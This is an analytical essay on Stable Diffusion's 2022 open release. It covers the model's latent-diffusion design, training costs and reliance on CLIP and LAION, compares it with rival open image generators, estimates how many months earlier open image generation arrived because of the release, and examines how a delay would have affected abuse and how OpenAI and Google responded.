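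The second network does the generating, and it only ever works on latents. In training, the software takes the latent of a real picture, mixes in a random amount of noise and asks the network to predict the noise from the noisy latent and the caption. It then adjusts the weights to make the error smaller:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

Here ε is the noise the software added, zₜ is the noisy latent, t indicates how much noise it contains, y is the caption and ε̂ is the network's prediction. E means the average over many images, captions and amounts of noise. To make a new picture, the software uses these predictions to remove the noise in perhaps 50 steps, then runs the decoder once.

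The prompt steers the process through cross-attention. A text encoder turns each part of the prompt into numbers. At several layers, the network compares every point in the picture with every part of the prompt, and each point draws most from the parts that match it best. If the prompt mentions a red hat, the points where the hat is forming draw mainly on those words.

Rombach and colleagues trained models with the same size and computing budget at six levels of image compression, from none to a 32-fold reduction in height and width. Training was slow with little or no compression, and images lost too much detail at 32-fold. Reductions of 4-fold to 16-fold worked well, and Stable Diffusion uses 8-fold.

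Before Stable Diffusion existed, the university group also trained a text-to-image model on LAION-400M. The model scored 12.63 on FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real photographs, where lower is better. That was close to the 12.24 of GLIDE, a then-recent OpenAI model with about four times as many weights.

Compression is a large part of why the finished model could run at home. Each of the 50 or so steps handles 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. The network was also small, with 0.86 billion weights against 6.5 billion for DALL-E 2, according to *Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2024). The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reported that users needed a graphics card with at least 5.1 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers had.

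Rombach and colleagues warned in their paper that lower costs could also make it easier to create and spread manipulated images. They added that deepfakes disproportionately affect women.

### Training Stable Diffusion

The developers trained the model in stages, first on small images and then on larger and more attractive ones.

| Version | Training steps | Image size | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
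| 1.1, first part | 237,000 | 256×256 | English part of LAION-5B |
| 1.1, second part | 194,000 | 512×512 | 170 million high-resolution images |
| 1.2 | 515,000 more | 512×512 | English images with a high predicted score for visual appeal |
| 1.3 | 195,000 more, starting from 1.2 | 512×512 | As for 1.2, with 10% of captions left out |
| 1.4 | 225,000 more, starting from 1.2 | 512×512 | A newer selection of appealing images, with 10% of captions left out |

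Each step used 2,048 images, so version 1.4 had processed about 2.4 billion by the end, counting repeats.

Leaving out some captions during training teaches the network to remove noise both with and without a prompt. When someone generates a picture, the software makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, improved the FID score of the Munich group's earlier text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63.

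The model card lists 256 A100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors, and a total of 150,000 processor-hours. If all 256 ran throughout, the work took a little over 24 days. Mostaque put the market price at about $600,000, or $4 per processor-hour. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, cites a lower figure from Mostaque, around $300,000. An hourly price of $2 would account for the difference, but Clark does not give an hourly price.

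Both figures cover only the computing for the final model, not salaries, failed experiments or the cost of building the dataset, CLIP and the autoencoder. The Decoder wrote that staff and data probably cost more, but that many companies could afford a training run at this price.

Mostaque guessed that DALL-E 2 had taken about a million processor-hours. Sehwag and colleagues use the same number in their comparison of models, possibly taken from him. For Google's Imagen they give the equivalent of about 171,000 hours, not much more than for Stable Diffusion. If the Imagen figure is right, Stable Diffusion's training compute was not unusually low, and compression mattered most for the people who used the trained model.

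Publicly funded supercomputers were another possible source of so much computing besides Stability AI. LAION, a non-profit, had already used one in Jülich, Germany, to train its own versions of CLIP on between 128 and 400 A100s, the same kind of hardware on a similar scale. It is less clear whether a public computing centre would have approved a month of training for an image generator that anyone could download.

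### What came from OpenAI and Google

Stable Diffusion, an open competitor to OpenAI's closed DALL-E 2, depended on CLIP, a model OpenAI had already published. LAION used CLIP to match captions with images, look for illegal material and flag sexual content. The program that scored images for visual appeal was also built on CLIP, and Stable Diffusion itself uses a larger version to process the user's prompt. In its paper, LAION thanked OpenAI for publishing CLIP, without which it could not have filtered the data this way.

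OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private. The company collected the image-text pairs by searching for matches to roughly 500,000 queries, keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Most attempts to reproduce CLIP still rely on LAION's datasets instead.

LAION's own version of CLIP came close to matching OpenAI's on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what a photograph shows. LAION's largest model trained on LAION-400M scored 72.8 per cent, compared with 75.6 for OpenAI's, and a model trained on the English part of LAION-5B scored 75.2. Other developers could then use LAION's version instead of OpenAI's, but LAION had selected its training images with OpenAI's CLIP.

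Stable Diffusion also borrowed an idea from Google's Imagen. In their earlier text-to-image model, Rombach and colleagues had trained the text encoder along with the rest. For Stable Diffusion they used one that others had already trained and left it unchanged, "as suggested in the Imagen paper", according to the model card. They chose CLIP, whereas Google had used a large language model. Google had kept Imagen's weights private, but the team could take the idea from the published paper.

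Google had in turn used LAION-400M to train Imagen, and it acknowledged using LAION's data for Parti, another image generator. LAION had filtered LAION-400M with OpenAI's CLIP, so Google was also relying indirectly on OpenAI. Schuhmann suspected that other large companies used LAION's data without disclosing it. The closed and open projects had been using each other's work all along, so it is difficult to treat the August release as the one moment when the capability spread beyond the closed labs.

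Other people were already using LAION's data and the same methods. One research group had trained an image generator, VQ-Diffusion, on LAION-400M. Clay Mullis, a LAION volunteer, took the version of GLIDE that OpenAI had published and trained it further on LAION's images until it could generate people again. This doesn't prove that any of them would soon have matched Stable Diffusion.

### The falling cost of training

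Training costs fell quickly after the release. Clark reports that MosaicML, a start-up that specialised in efficient training, worked out how to train a Stable Diffusion model for $160,000 within a few months, and for less than $50,000 by spring 2023.

Patel, Yuen and colleagues describe in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)* how MosaicML reproduced the base model of Stable Diffusion 2. Most of the savings came from ordinary engineering. For example, the usual software reran the autoencoder and CLIP each time an image came up in training, although the result was always the same. MosaicML ran them once and stored the results. It also used less precise arithmetic where this did no harm, and averaged the weights over the last 3.5 per cent of training instead of all of it. Patel and colleagues estimated that with these changes training would take 21,000 A100-hours and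 cost less than $42,000. The actual run cost $47,700, including time lost to evaluation and hardware failures.

Sehwag and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, went much further in 2024. They divided each latent into patches and hid three-quarters of the patches during most of the training, which saved most of the computation. Hiding that many normally ruins the result, so they first passed all the patches through a small network that mixed information between them, and the patches that remained carried some information about the whole picture. The training cost $1,890 and used 37 million images. The model's FID score was 12.66, slightly worse than the 11.18 they measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it did slightly better on a test of whether pictures contain the objects and colours in the prompt.

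In March 2026 a team at Photoroom, a photo-editing company, trained a model in 24 hours for about $1,500, as the team describes in Hugging Face's *PRX Part 3* (2026). The model produces larger pictures than the first Stable Diffusion models and follows prompts well, though the team still saw odd anatomy and flaws in texture. Better methods and hardware let the team skip the autoencoder and train directly on pixels, which had been too expensive for most researchers in 2021.

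| Model | Year | Processor-hours | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 2022 | 150,000 (A100) | about $600,000 |
| MosaicML's reproduction of version 2 (estimate) | 2023 | about 21,000 (A100) | under $42,000 |
| Sony AI's low-budget model | 2024 | about 1,270 (A100 equivalent) | $1,890 |
| Photoroom's one-day model | 2026 | 768 (H200, a newer processor) | about $1,500 |

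Some of the fall in cost is due to cheaper processor time. Sony AI assumed a price of $1.50 per A100-hour, compared with Mostaque's $4. At Mostaque's price, Sony AI's model would have cost about $5,000, still less than a hundredth of the original's cost.

The later models also benefited from Stable Diffusion. Sony AI used the autoencoder from a later Stable Diffusion model, and 15 million of its 37 million training images came from image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In a later version of the paper, Sehwag and the same colleagues found that generated images alone were enough for good results. Photoroom trained only on generated images. The costs of these models therefore do not show what a newcomer would have paid if nobody had released an open model in 2022.

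MosaicML's figures are a better guide because its main savings did not depend on having Stable Diffusion's weights. CLIP, LAION-5B and the Munich group's code and autoencoders were also all public before August 2022. Without Stability AI's funding, another group could probably have trained a similar model by the spring of 2023 for $50,000 to $160,000, if it had engineers as good as MosaicML's and was willing to publish the result.

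## How much sooner open image generation arrived

A group that can afford to train a model like Stable Diffusion may choose not to release it, as OpenAI and Google did with theirs. Other groups' actual releases, and their dates, are therefore a better guide than their budgets to how much difference the August release made.

Acceleration is the number of months between Stable Diffusion's release on 22 August 2022 and when someone else would have released a comparable open model. To give the same people the same tool, that model would have to make pictures of about the same quality, be available to download and alter on similar terms, and run on a home computer.

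The estimate also has to assume that nobody outside the project received the weights in August. If the partners had cancelled the public release at the last minute, very little would have changed, because people would have used the copy that had already leaked.

### Open models before August 2022

Sehwag and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an FID of 11.18, where lower is better. The measure is rough, and results depend on who runs the test. *Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues, 2023) reports 15.10 for a model whose developers had reported 7.19. Testers also commonly shrink the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels first, so the score doesn't reflect any higher resolution. Stable Diffusion's pictures had four times that many pixels.

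The first serious open copy of OpenAI's original DALL-E came from Sber, a Russian bank. The oldest files in the *ruDALL-E* repository date from November 2021, ten months after OpenAI announced DALL-E. According to Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)*, the model had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 120 million captioned images. It worked in Russian, and prompts in other languages were translated automatically. The software made several pictures for each prompt, used a second model to pick the one that best matched the prompt, and enlarged it to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

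Sber easily met the condition on terms because it released ruDALL-E under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, according to Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*. Hardware was not much of an obstacle either. People ran the model in free online notebooks, and a list of tools kept by the forum user Wiskkey includes one for fine-tuning it with 16 gigabytes of memory. The problem was image quality. Razzhigaev and colleagues give the model an FID of 20.00, where lower is better, compared with 17.89 for the original DALL-E and 10.39 for DALL-E 2. Sber also had a larger model, Kandinsky, with 12 billion weights and an FID of 15.4, but PyPI's *rudalle* shows that people had to request access to it.

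OpenAI itself released a model in December 2021, but only a reduced version of GLIDE. In the *GLIDE* paper, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) warned that releasing the full model without safeguards would make it much easier for unskilled people to create convincing deepfakes. They withheld the full model, which had 3.5 billion weights, and released one with 300 million. They removed pictures of people from the smaller model's training data, along with several kinds of violent images and hate symbols. They then tried to make the model produce recognisable people and could not.

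They also checked whether users could get round this by combining the small model with other public software. Paired with a program that used CLIP to steer the picture, the model produced some recognisable facial expressions. But the program did about as well with an older public model, so the release seemed to add little risk. A LAION volunteer later trained the model further, which undid the filtering of people, but the model's small size was a more lasting limit. Another 300-million-weight model, which OpenAI trained on unfiltered data, often gave objects the wrong attributes. Razzhigaev and colleagues list GLIDE among open models with a score of 12.24, but that score is for the full model, which OpenAI never released.

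In China, researchers at Tsinghua University had been working on the same problem with Alibaba and BAAI, a Beijing research institute. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) presented *CogView*, with 4 billion weights, four months after DALL-E. Its successor, *CogView2*, by Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2022), followed DALL-E 2 within weeks. It had 6 billion weights and was trained on about 30 million captioned images, most of which the group had already collected for the first version. BAAI supported the computing. The model's files were on Hugging Face by 22 June 2022 under an Apache licence, as the upload history of THUDM's *CogView2* (2022) shows.

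CogView2 therefore came out two months before Stable Diffusion, without relying on Stability AI or LAION. Ding and colleagues called it competitive with DALL-E 2, but their evidence was thin. Their table gives CogView2 an FID of 24.0 and DALL-E 2 one of 10.9, where lower is better. They argued that the score was unfair to their model, partly because they had to translate the English test captions into Chinese. They were right that FID can mislead, since further training on photographs like those in the test improved their score to 17.5 but made human raters like the pictures less. However, the raters did not compare CogView2 with DALL-E 2. CogView2 also fails the hardware test, because according to the instructions in *Generate vivid Images for Chinese / English text*, the project's code page, users should run it on an A100, a data-centre processor.

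The free website Craiyon, which grew out of DALL-E Mini, was better known that summer. Its small pictures with smeared faces were popular as jokes and would not have fooled anyone.

The Munich group's earlier text-to-image model came closest to Stable Diffusion, with an FID not far from it. Rombach and colleagues built it before Stability AI took part, and they published models along with their code. But it made small pictures, which FID does not penalise, and it also relied on LAION-400M. Because of this model, it is hard to say that the public had nothing similar before August 2022. But it came from the same people, so it is little help in judging who else would have released one.

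### The models that followed

The nearest independent rival was Karlo, from the South Korean company Kakao Brain. Choi reported in *Kakao Brain Unveils AI Artist 'Karlo 1.0' Model* that it was released on December 1, 2022. That was 101 days after Stable Diffusion's release.

Karlo followed the design of DALL-E 2 rather than latent diffusion. One network turned the prompt into CLIP's numerical description of an image, a second used that description to generate a 64-by-64-pixel image, and a third enlarged the result to 256 by 256. Together the networks had about 3.3 billion weights, according to Kakao Brain's *Karlo-v1.0.alpha on COYO-100M and CC15M*. The company trained them on 115 million captioned images, none from LAION, and used OpenAI's CLIP for the image descriptions. Karlo's FID was 14.43.

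Kakao Brain ran Karlo on a data-centre card with 32 gigabytes of memory. But the weights of its three networks take up only about 6.6 gigabytes in the half-precision format that its instructions recommend, so people could probably have run it on a good gaming card. Its licence was equivalent to Stable Diffusion's, but its picture quality fell short, with a quarter of the pixels and a worse score. Kakao Brain offered a better version, trained on more and better data, through its own app.

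In 2023 Sber released a much stronger model, again called Kandinsky, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that it has 3.3 billion weights and an FID of 8.03, slightly better than the 8.59 they list for Stable Diffusion 2.1. It qualifies as a comparable open model, but its developers, citing the Munich group, chose latent diffusion because it was cheaper to train, and they trained its autoencoder on high-resolution images from LAION. Kandinsky therefore shows what another company could do without Stability AI's money once the method and data were public.

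DeepFloyd IF, the model with the disputed FID score, also came out in 2023, but it was not an independent release because DeepFloyd was a laboratory within Stability AI. PixArt-α, from late 2023, is more independent but came out too late to be strong evidence about 2022. It has only 0.61 billion weights, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), and it also uses latent diffusion.

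| Model | Weights public | Size (billions of weights) | FID | Licence | Debt to Stability AI or LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruDALL-E Malevich | November 2021 | 1.3 | 20.00 | Apache 2.0 | No Stability AI money |
| GLIDE, reduced | December 2021 | 0.3 | No score for this version | Free download | None |
| CogView2 | June 2022 | 6 | 24.0 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Munich group's earlier model | Before August 2022 | About a quarter of full GLIDE | 12.63 | Free download | LAION-400M |
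| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | 0.86 | 11.18 (version 1.5) | OpenRAIL-M | Both |
| Karlo | December 2022 | 3.3 | 14.43 | OpenRAIL-M | None |
| Kandinsky 2 | 2023 | 3.3 | 8.03 | Apache 2.0 | LAION images for the autoencoder |

Before 2023, no model in the table matched Stable Diffusion on all three conditions without using the Munich group's work. This is some evidence that a replacement was more than a few weeks away.

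### Without the money, the dataset or the method

Whether someone else would have released an open image generator, and how soon, depends on whether we imagine a world without Stability AI's funding, without LAION's image collection, or without the Munich group's work on latent diffusion.

Without Stability AI's money, the researchers would still have had their method, their code and LAION-5B, but they would have needed roughly 150,000 processor-hours from somewhere else. They may have needed more, because Mostaque said the company had used about 2 million hours on experiments, 13 times as many, according to Latent Space. At his price of $4 an hour, those experiments cost $8 million. Another funder would not have had to repeat all of them, but a group with money for only one attempt has to work more cautiously, and if the attempt fails, it may have to wait months for another.

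Other possible sources were Runway, which was clearly willing to release weights, and a public supercomputer like the one LAION had used. Either could plausibly have supported a smaller training run in late 2022 or early 2023. The Munich researchers might also have moved on to another project.

LAION-5B was easier to replace than its size suggests, even though Schuhmann and colleagues calculated that its English part was more than 20 times larger than any other public English collection. The next largest in their comparison, YFCC100M, had 100 million pictures from the photo site Flickr, but OpenAI had found only 15 million of those usable for training CLIP. Two widely used collections built from web captions had 3 million and 12 million images.

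But eight days after Stable Diffusion came out, Kakao Brain opened a public repository for COYO-700M, a collection of 747 million captioned images. Ecosyste.ms' *COYO-700M* gives the date as 30 August 2022. Kakao Brain had built the dataset from Common Crawl without human labelling, much as LAION had done. Collecting that many images takes longer than eight days, so the work must have started before the release. In a December talk about the dataset, Byeon (2022) began with the hundreds of millions of images that OpenAI had used for CLIP and DALL-E, then turned to Google and Microsoft. This suggests that Kakao Brain was trying to catch up with the large companies, as LAION had been, and would have built the dataset without Stable Diffusion.

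Another team also had the means to collect a large dataset. For *Large-scale Bilingual Language-Image Contrastive Learning*, published in March 2022, it repeated LAION's procedure to collect 70 million English image-text pairs and also gathered 708 million Korean ones. The team had LAION-400M's recipe to follow, so this is weaker evidence of what would have happened without LAION. An image generator does not need billions of pictures. Karlo and ruDALL-E each used little more than 100 million. Without LAION, the Munich group could have trained on COYO-700M from September 2022, which would probably have delayed it by a few months.

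Latent diffusion would have been the hardest of the three to do without. According to Rombach and colleagues, one leading diffusion model that worked on full images took about five days to produce 50,000 samples on an A100, or nearly nine seconds each. GLIDE took 15 seconds per picture on the same kind of processor. A gaming card would have taken far longer, and larger pictures would have taken longer still. Developers could get round this by generating tiny pictures and enlarging them, as Karlo did, but Karlo's results suggest that this approach was still limited at the end of 2022.

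Other open models compressed images into sequences of symbols and predicted the symbols one after another. The Munich group had contributed to that approach too. CogView2's image compression was modelled partly on the group's earlier method, VQGAN, and Kakao Brain used a training technique similar to VQGAN's for the last step of Karlo. Latent diffusion itself had precursors, and Rombach and colleagues cite earlier work that combined image compression with related methods, though with weaker results or on narrower subjects such as faces. Somebody else would probably have developed a practical version, but it might have taken another year or two.

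The case without Stability AI's money is the most useful of the three for judging the August 2022 decision to release Stable Diffusion. The method and LAION-5B were already public, and both would have remained so if the release had been cancelled.

### Why the dates mislead

Karlo appeared three months after Stable Diffusion, but might have appeared later without it. Kakao Brain used a licence equivalent to Stable Diffusion's and said so, which shows that it had Stable Diffusion in mind when it chose the terms. It might have kept the model for its app if no company had yet attracted so much attention by publishing one. Sber had kept its 12-billion-weight model behind a request form, then released its 2023 model to everyone. Stable Diffusion may have encouraged that change, although Sber had already released ruDALL-E openly. To the extent that later releases were responses to Stable Diffusion,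 the gaps between release dates understate how much sooner open image generation arrived because of it.

Stable Diffusion also removed much of the reason to build a rival. From August 2022, researchers could download an open image generator, and start-ups could fine-tune it for a small fraction of the cost of training their own. LAION's volunteers, who had been training open versions of DALL-E and GLIDE, had much less reason to continue. Some of these projects might have produced a comparable model in the autumn of 2022 or the following winter. Stable Diffusion made that unnecessary, so the lack of rival models exaggerates how much sooner it made open image generation available.

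It is hard to tell which effect was larger. There is more direct evidence for imitation because the licence is on record, while abandoned projects rarely leave evidence. The lack of a good rival in late 2022 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### An estimate

Latent Space's chronology of open copies of earlier models offers another check on the timing, because those copies appeared before Stable Diffusion could influence anyone. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it considered too dangerous to release in full, in February 2019, and two master's students had copied it by August. The first open alternatives to GPT-3, announced in May 2020, came after ten months, but the largest had only 2.7 billion weights against GPT-3's 175 billion. A model of the same size took two years, and Meta released it only to researchers. Sber released a somewhat weaker copy of the first DALL-E after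 ten months.

If an open copy of DALL-E 2 had taken six months from the announcement in April 2022, it would have arrived in October, and Stable Diffusion's lead would have been less than two months. A ten-month delay would put the copy in February 2023 and make the lead between five and six months. A two-year delay would put it in the spring of 2024 and make the lead about 20 months. The 20-month estimate is probably too high, because GPT-3 was far more expensive to copy than an image generator. The two-month estimate is probably too low, because copying GPT-2 did not require a new dataset of captioned images, and nobody in the table above was close to releasing a good image generator in October.

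Open image generation probably arrived six to eight months sooner than it otherwise would have, with a reasonable range of 3 to 14 months. The lower end is based on Karlo's date and generously assumes that Kakao Brain or somebody else would have had a better model ready by then. The upper end is based on October 2023, when Razzhigaev and colleagues described an open model of at least equal quality from a company without Stability AI's backing. The middle estimate falls between the date suggested by the ten-month interval for the first DALL-E and the spring of 2023, when MosaicML could train a similar model for less than $50,000. It is also consistent with Mostaque's expectation that open models would not reach this quality before 2023.

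The release dates and most of the model sizes are well documented, but the range is a judgement, and someone who weighed the same evidence differently could reasonably choose 2 months or 18. Less than one month would be surprising, because there is no sign that another group had a finished model and a plan to publish it. More than two years would also be surprising, because by 2024 a competent team could train such a model for less than $2,000, and it would have been strange if all of those teams had declined to publish.

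The range assumes that only the release and Stability AI's money were missing. If LAION had been missing, the range would shift later by perhaps one to three months. If latent diffusion had been missing, an acceleration of one to two years is more plausible, but this is little more than a guess.

On this estimate, open image generation arrived six to eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. That is a real difference but not an enormous one, so both sides of the argument about inevitability were partly right. Somebody else would very probably have released a comparable model, as Parmy Olson wrote, but probably not within weeks. Casper and colleagues were right that the release need not have happened this soon. When a commenter told them that someone else would build such models if OpenAI did not, they replied that the result would not have been similar to what happened.

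### What a delay is worth

If the model had been released a year later, abuse would have started and spread a year later too. On any given date, the world would be where it otherwise was a year earlier, so the delay would have spared people the most recent year of abuse. If abuse grows after the release, counting only the first year's abuse, when few people yet knew how to misuse the model, gives far too low a figure.

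An invented example makes this clearer. Suppose that the rate of new cases starts at zero on the day of the release and rises steadily, by 100 cases a month every month. After t months, people are creating 100 × t new cases a month, and the total so far is

total = 50 × t²

After 40 months the total is 50 × 40², or 80,000. If the release had come 12 months later, only 28 months would have passed by the same date, and the total would be 50 × 28², or 39,200. The delay would prevent 40,800 cases, slightly more than half. The first 12 months of the original process account for only 7,200 cases, so subtracting just those would underestimate the benefit by a factor of almost six.

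With the same invented growth, delays within the estimated range would have these effects:

| Delay in months | Total 40 months after the original date | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 68,450 | 11,550 |
| 7 | 54,450 | 25,550 |
| 12 | 39,200 | 40,800 |
| 14 | 33,800 | 46,200 |

In general, if r(t) is the number of new cases a month t months after the release, and T is the number of months from the original release to the date of the count, a delay of Δ months prevents

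∫ r(t) dt, from t = T − Δ to t = T

This is the area under the last Δ months of the curve. If growth stops, the benefit stops growing too. Suppose the monthly number in the example levels off at 2,400 after two years. A 12-month delay then prevents 28,800 cases by month 40, and that total doesn't rise afterward.

Reports of child exploitation involving generative AI grew after 2022, though not in a straight line. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. If actual abuse had grown that steeply, even a short delay would have prevented a large share of it. But reports also rise when companies look harder or start reporting, and these figures include other kinds of child exploitation and models other than Stable Diffusion. They support the assumption that abuse grew, but they can't be used as the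 number of cases in the formula.

The calculation also assumes that the delayed process would have grown at the same speed as the original, which is doubtful. A model released in 2023 might have been better and easier to use, and people would have had faster graphics cards. If the monthly number of cases in the example rose by 200 each month after the delayed release, instead of 100, the total after the remaining 28 months would be 78,400. The year's delay would then have prevented only 1,600 cases, and within another month the delayed total would have overtaken the original.

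Abuse might have grown faster after a later release, because much of it depended on tools that other people added to the model. One was DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method invented outside the Stable Diffusion project that can teach a model what a particular person looks like from a few photographs. Latent Space reports that outsiders had an open version working within 12 days and cut its memory requirements by 79 per cent in the next 25 days. If the model had come out in the spring of 2023, DreamBooth would already have existed, and users might have passed through the slow early months in weeks. In the extreme case, where abuse immediately reaches the level it would have reached by that date without the delay, a 12-month delay prevents only the first 7,200 cases.

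This extreme is unlikely, because people developed many of the tools by experimenting with Stable Diffusion. They could hardly have made a model easier to run at home, or built a simple interface for it, before outsiders had the weights. Communities also took time to form and to share what they had learned. A later release would have had a faster start than the original, but people would still have had to learn some of this after it.

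The replacement might also have been harder to abuse. Kakao Brain removed captions with sexual words from COYO-700M, and the Kandinsky team removed images marked as harmful or abusive from its training data. Stable Diffusion's first versions had no comparable filter for sexual images. If one of these other models had become the standard that everyone adapted, cases of abuse might have increased more slowly, and the delay would have been worth more than the table suggests. This depends on how well the effects of such filtering last when users retrain a model.

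Some of the cases counted as prevented would have happened anyway by other means. Kamachee and colleagues note that tools for making fake nude pictures had been spreading since 2017, so a person without Stable Diffusion in late 2022 could still have used one of them. The curve should include only the cases that the new model added.

Delay would have affected lawful uses in the same way. If artists, researchers and businesses found more uses for the model every month, a release seven months later would have deprived them of the most recent seven months of that growth, not the first seven.

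## How rival companies and lawmakers responded

The release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 may also have influenced rival companies and lawmakers. If it pushed OpenAI and Google to drop precautions, it did harm beyond what its own users caused. If it pushed lawmakers to act, delaying the release might have delayed new laws. But several of these changes were already under way when it came out, so their timing alone doesn't show that the release caused them.

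### Why OpenAI dropped its waiting list

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September 2022, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits improved safety systems, including filters that were better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and new ways to detect and stop misuse. By then more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2 to make over 2 million images a day.

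In reporting the news, VentureBeat noted the growing number of start-ups with more accessible image generators, and named Midjourney and Stability AI. About two weeks later, *An OpenAI Story*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributed the decision to pressure from Stability AI, but cited nobody inside OpenAI.

| Date in 2022 | Access to DALL-E 2 | Rival models |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | None of similar quality open to the public |
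| Mid-May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Google describes Imagen but does not release it |
| 20 July | A million people invited over the following weeks | Midjourney in open beta since mid-July |
| 19 September | Users may upload and edit photographs of faces | Stable Diffusion public since 22 August |
| 28 September | Anyone may sign up | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion |
| 3 November | Developers may build DALL-E into their own products | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion |

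OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2 most in July 2022, when it invited a million people. It had been admitting 1,000 a week, so it could have let in only about 10,000 before then. The invitations came a month before anyone could freely download Stable Diffusion. Midjourney had opened about a week before the invitations, which left OpenAI little time to plan a paid service in response. OpenAI had already shortened the waitlist a great deal by the time it removed it in late September.

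OpenAI had also given the safety explanation before September, so it did not invent it then to hide a reaction to Stable Diffusion. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, an OpenAI post from the preview period, described a change that produced more varied people for prompts such as "firefighter". The company wrote that this and its improved filters had given it the confidence to invite more users. But a company in a hurry would have written much the same thing, and OpenAI published no test result to explain why DALL-E was ready in late September and not a few months later.

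OpenAI's filters still had gaps. On the day the waitlist ended, the Washington Post published *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*, for which a reporter had uploaded and edited well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, although the rules excluded public figures. The reporter also generated realistic pictures of protesters breaking down the gates of the White House. OpenAI's safety systems may well have improved since the spring, but not enough for safety alone to explain the timing.

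OpenAI also had a financial reason to end its waiting list. It had been selling credits since July, and the possible customers in its queue could now use Stable Diffusion for free. They could also use Midjourney, a closed rival with no waiting list and fewer restrictions. By October, Midjourney had more than three million members on Discord, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Picciano's *A Coming-Out Party for Stable Diffusion Image Generator and Generative A.I*. OpenAI would therefore have risked losing customers to Midjourney even if Stability AI had cancelled its release.

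### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in private

Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its leaders were watching Stability AI closely. On 1 October 2022, three days after the waiting list ended, chief executive Sam Altman told the board in an email that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (Willison, 2026). He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to find funding.

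*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes text messages from the same year. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that the company was treating open source as a side show and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible, partly to reduce competition. But she objected to rushing something out within a couple of weeks because OpenAI had heard that Stability AI was about to open a similar model. She wrote that this was "not in line at all with my motivations".

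These messages are good evidence that Stability AI influenced OpenAI's thinking about open models, but much weaker evidence about DALL-E. Altman's email concerned a language model, Heath does not identify the model that Murati meant, and nobody mentions the waiting list. The pressure also did not produce quick results, since OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025.

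Competition probably led OpenAI to end its waiting list sooner, but only by weeks or a few months, and Midjourney was partly responsible. OpenAI had already issued a million invitations in July 2022, so it seems very unlikely that it would have kept the waiting list well into 2023.

### Faces, developers and Google's first demos

OpenAI's rules on faces are a weaker example of a company giving way than they first appear. About 25 outside researchers who tested DALL-E 2 for OpenAI before the April preview recommended that it not let users generate or upload realistic faces at all. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI kept the ability to generate them because Murati said removing it would have stopped the company from learning how to do it safely. Instead, OpenAI told early users not to share such pictures on social media.

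OpenAI lifted that ban on sharing in June, two months before Stable Diffusion came out. Murati said the company was confident that it could intervene if something went wrong. OpenAI still rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces until 19 September, when it emailed users that they could edit them. *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (Nono.MA, 2022) quotes the email, in which OpenAI mentioned a surgeon who used DALL-E to show patients the likely results of reconstructive surgery, as well as people who wanted to try out hairstyles. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) also reported user demand and better safety systems as the reasons.

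The timing fits a response to Stable Diffusion, which let people edit any face. But OpenAI had already started loosening its rules, and its users had been asking for more freedom. An OpenAI community liaison told the Post that users had wanted the company to trust them "this whole time". A free model without such rules must have made their complaints harder to ignore, though nobody has published evidence that it was the deciding factor.

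There is less reason to credit Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's programming interface, which lets developers send requests to DALL-E from their own products. OpenAI was already testing it with several customers when the waiting list ended, and it sold access to GPT-3 in the same way. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) announced the interface on 3 November, when DALL-E had 3 million users. Microsoft was building the model into a design app and its search engine. Tech Brew's *A breakout year for AI art brings as many questions as answers* (2022) reported that one early customer, the clothing-design platform Cala, had about 370 sign-ups from brands and designers in its first week with DALL-E, compared with about 50 before. The interface widened access to DALL-E, but OpenAI kept control by applying its filters to these requests.

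Google did little in response. On 2 November it previewed two text-to-image demos for AI Test Kitchen, its app for trying experimental systems, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022). In City Dreamer, users could choose a theme such as pumpkins or denim, and Imagen would draw buildings to match, while in Wobble they could design a small monster. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Text-To-Image AI Model Imagen*, contrasted Google's approach with that of OpenAI and Stability AI, which were rushing to sell the technology.

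Google had announced AI Test Kitchen, a place for such demos, in May 2022, before Stable Diffusion existed. Users could not type whatever they liked there, and Google kept Imagen's weights and code private. Stable Diffusion's release had little effect on Google's openness that year, although Mostaque had hoped it would force large companies to open up.

### The $101 million investment

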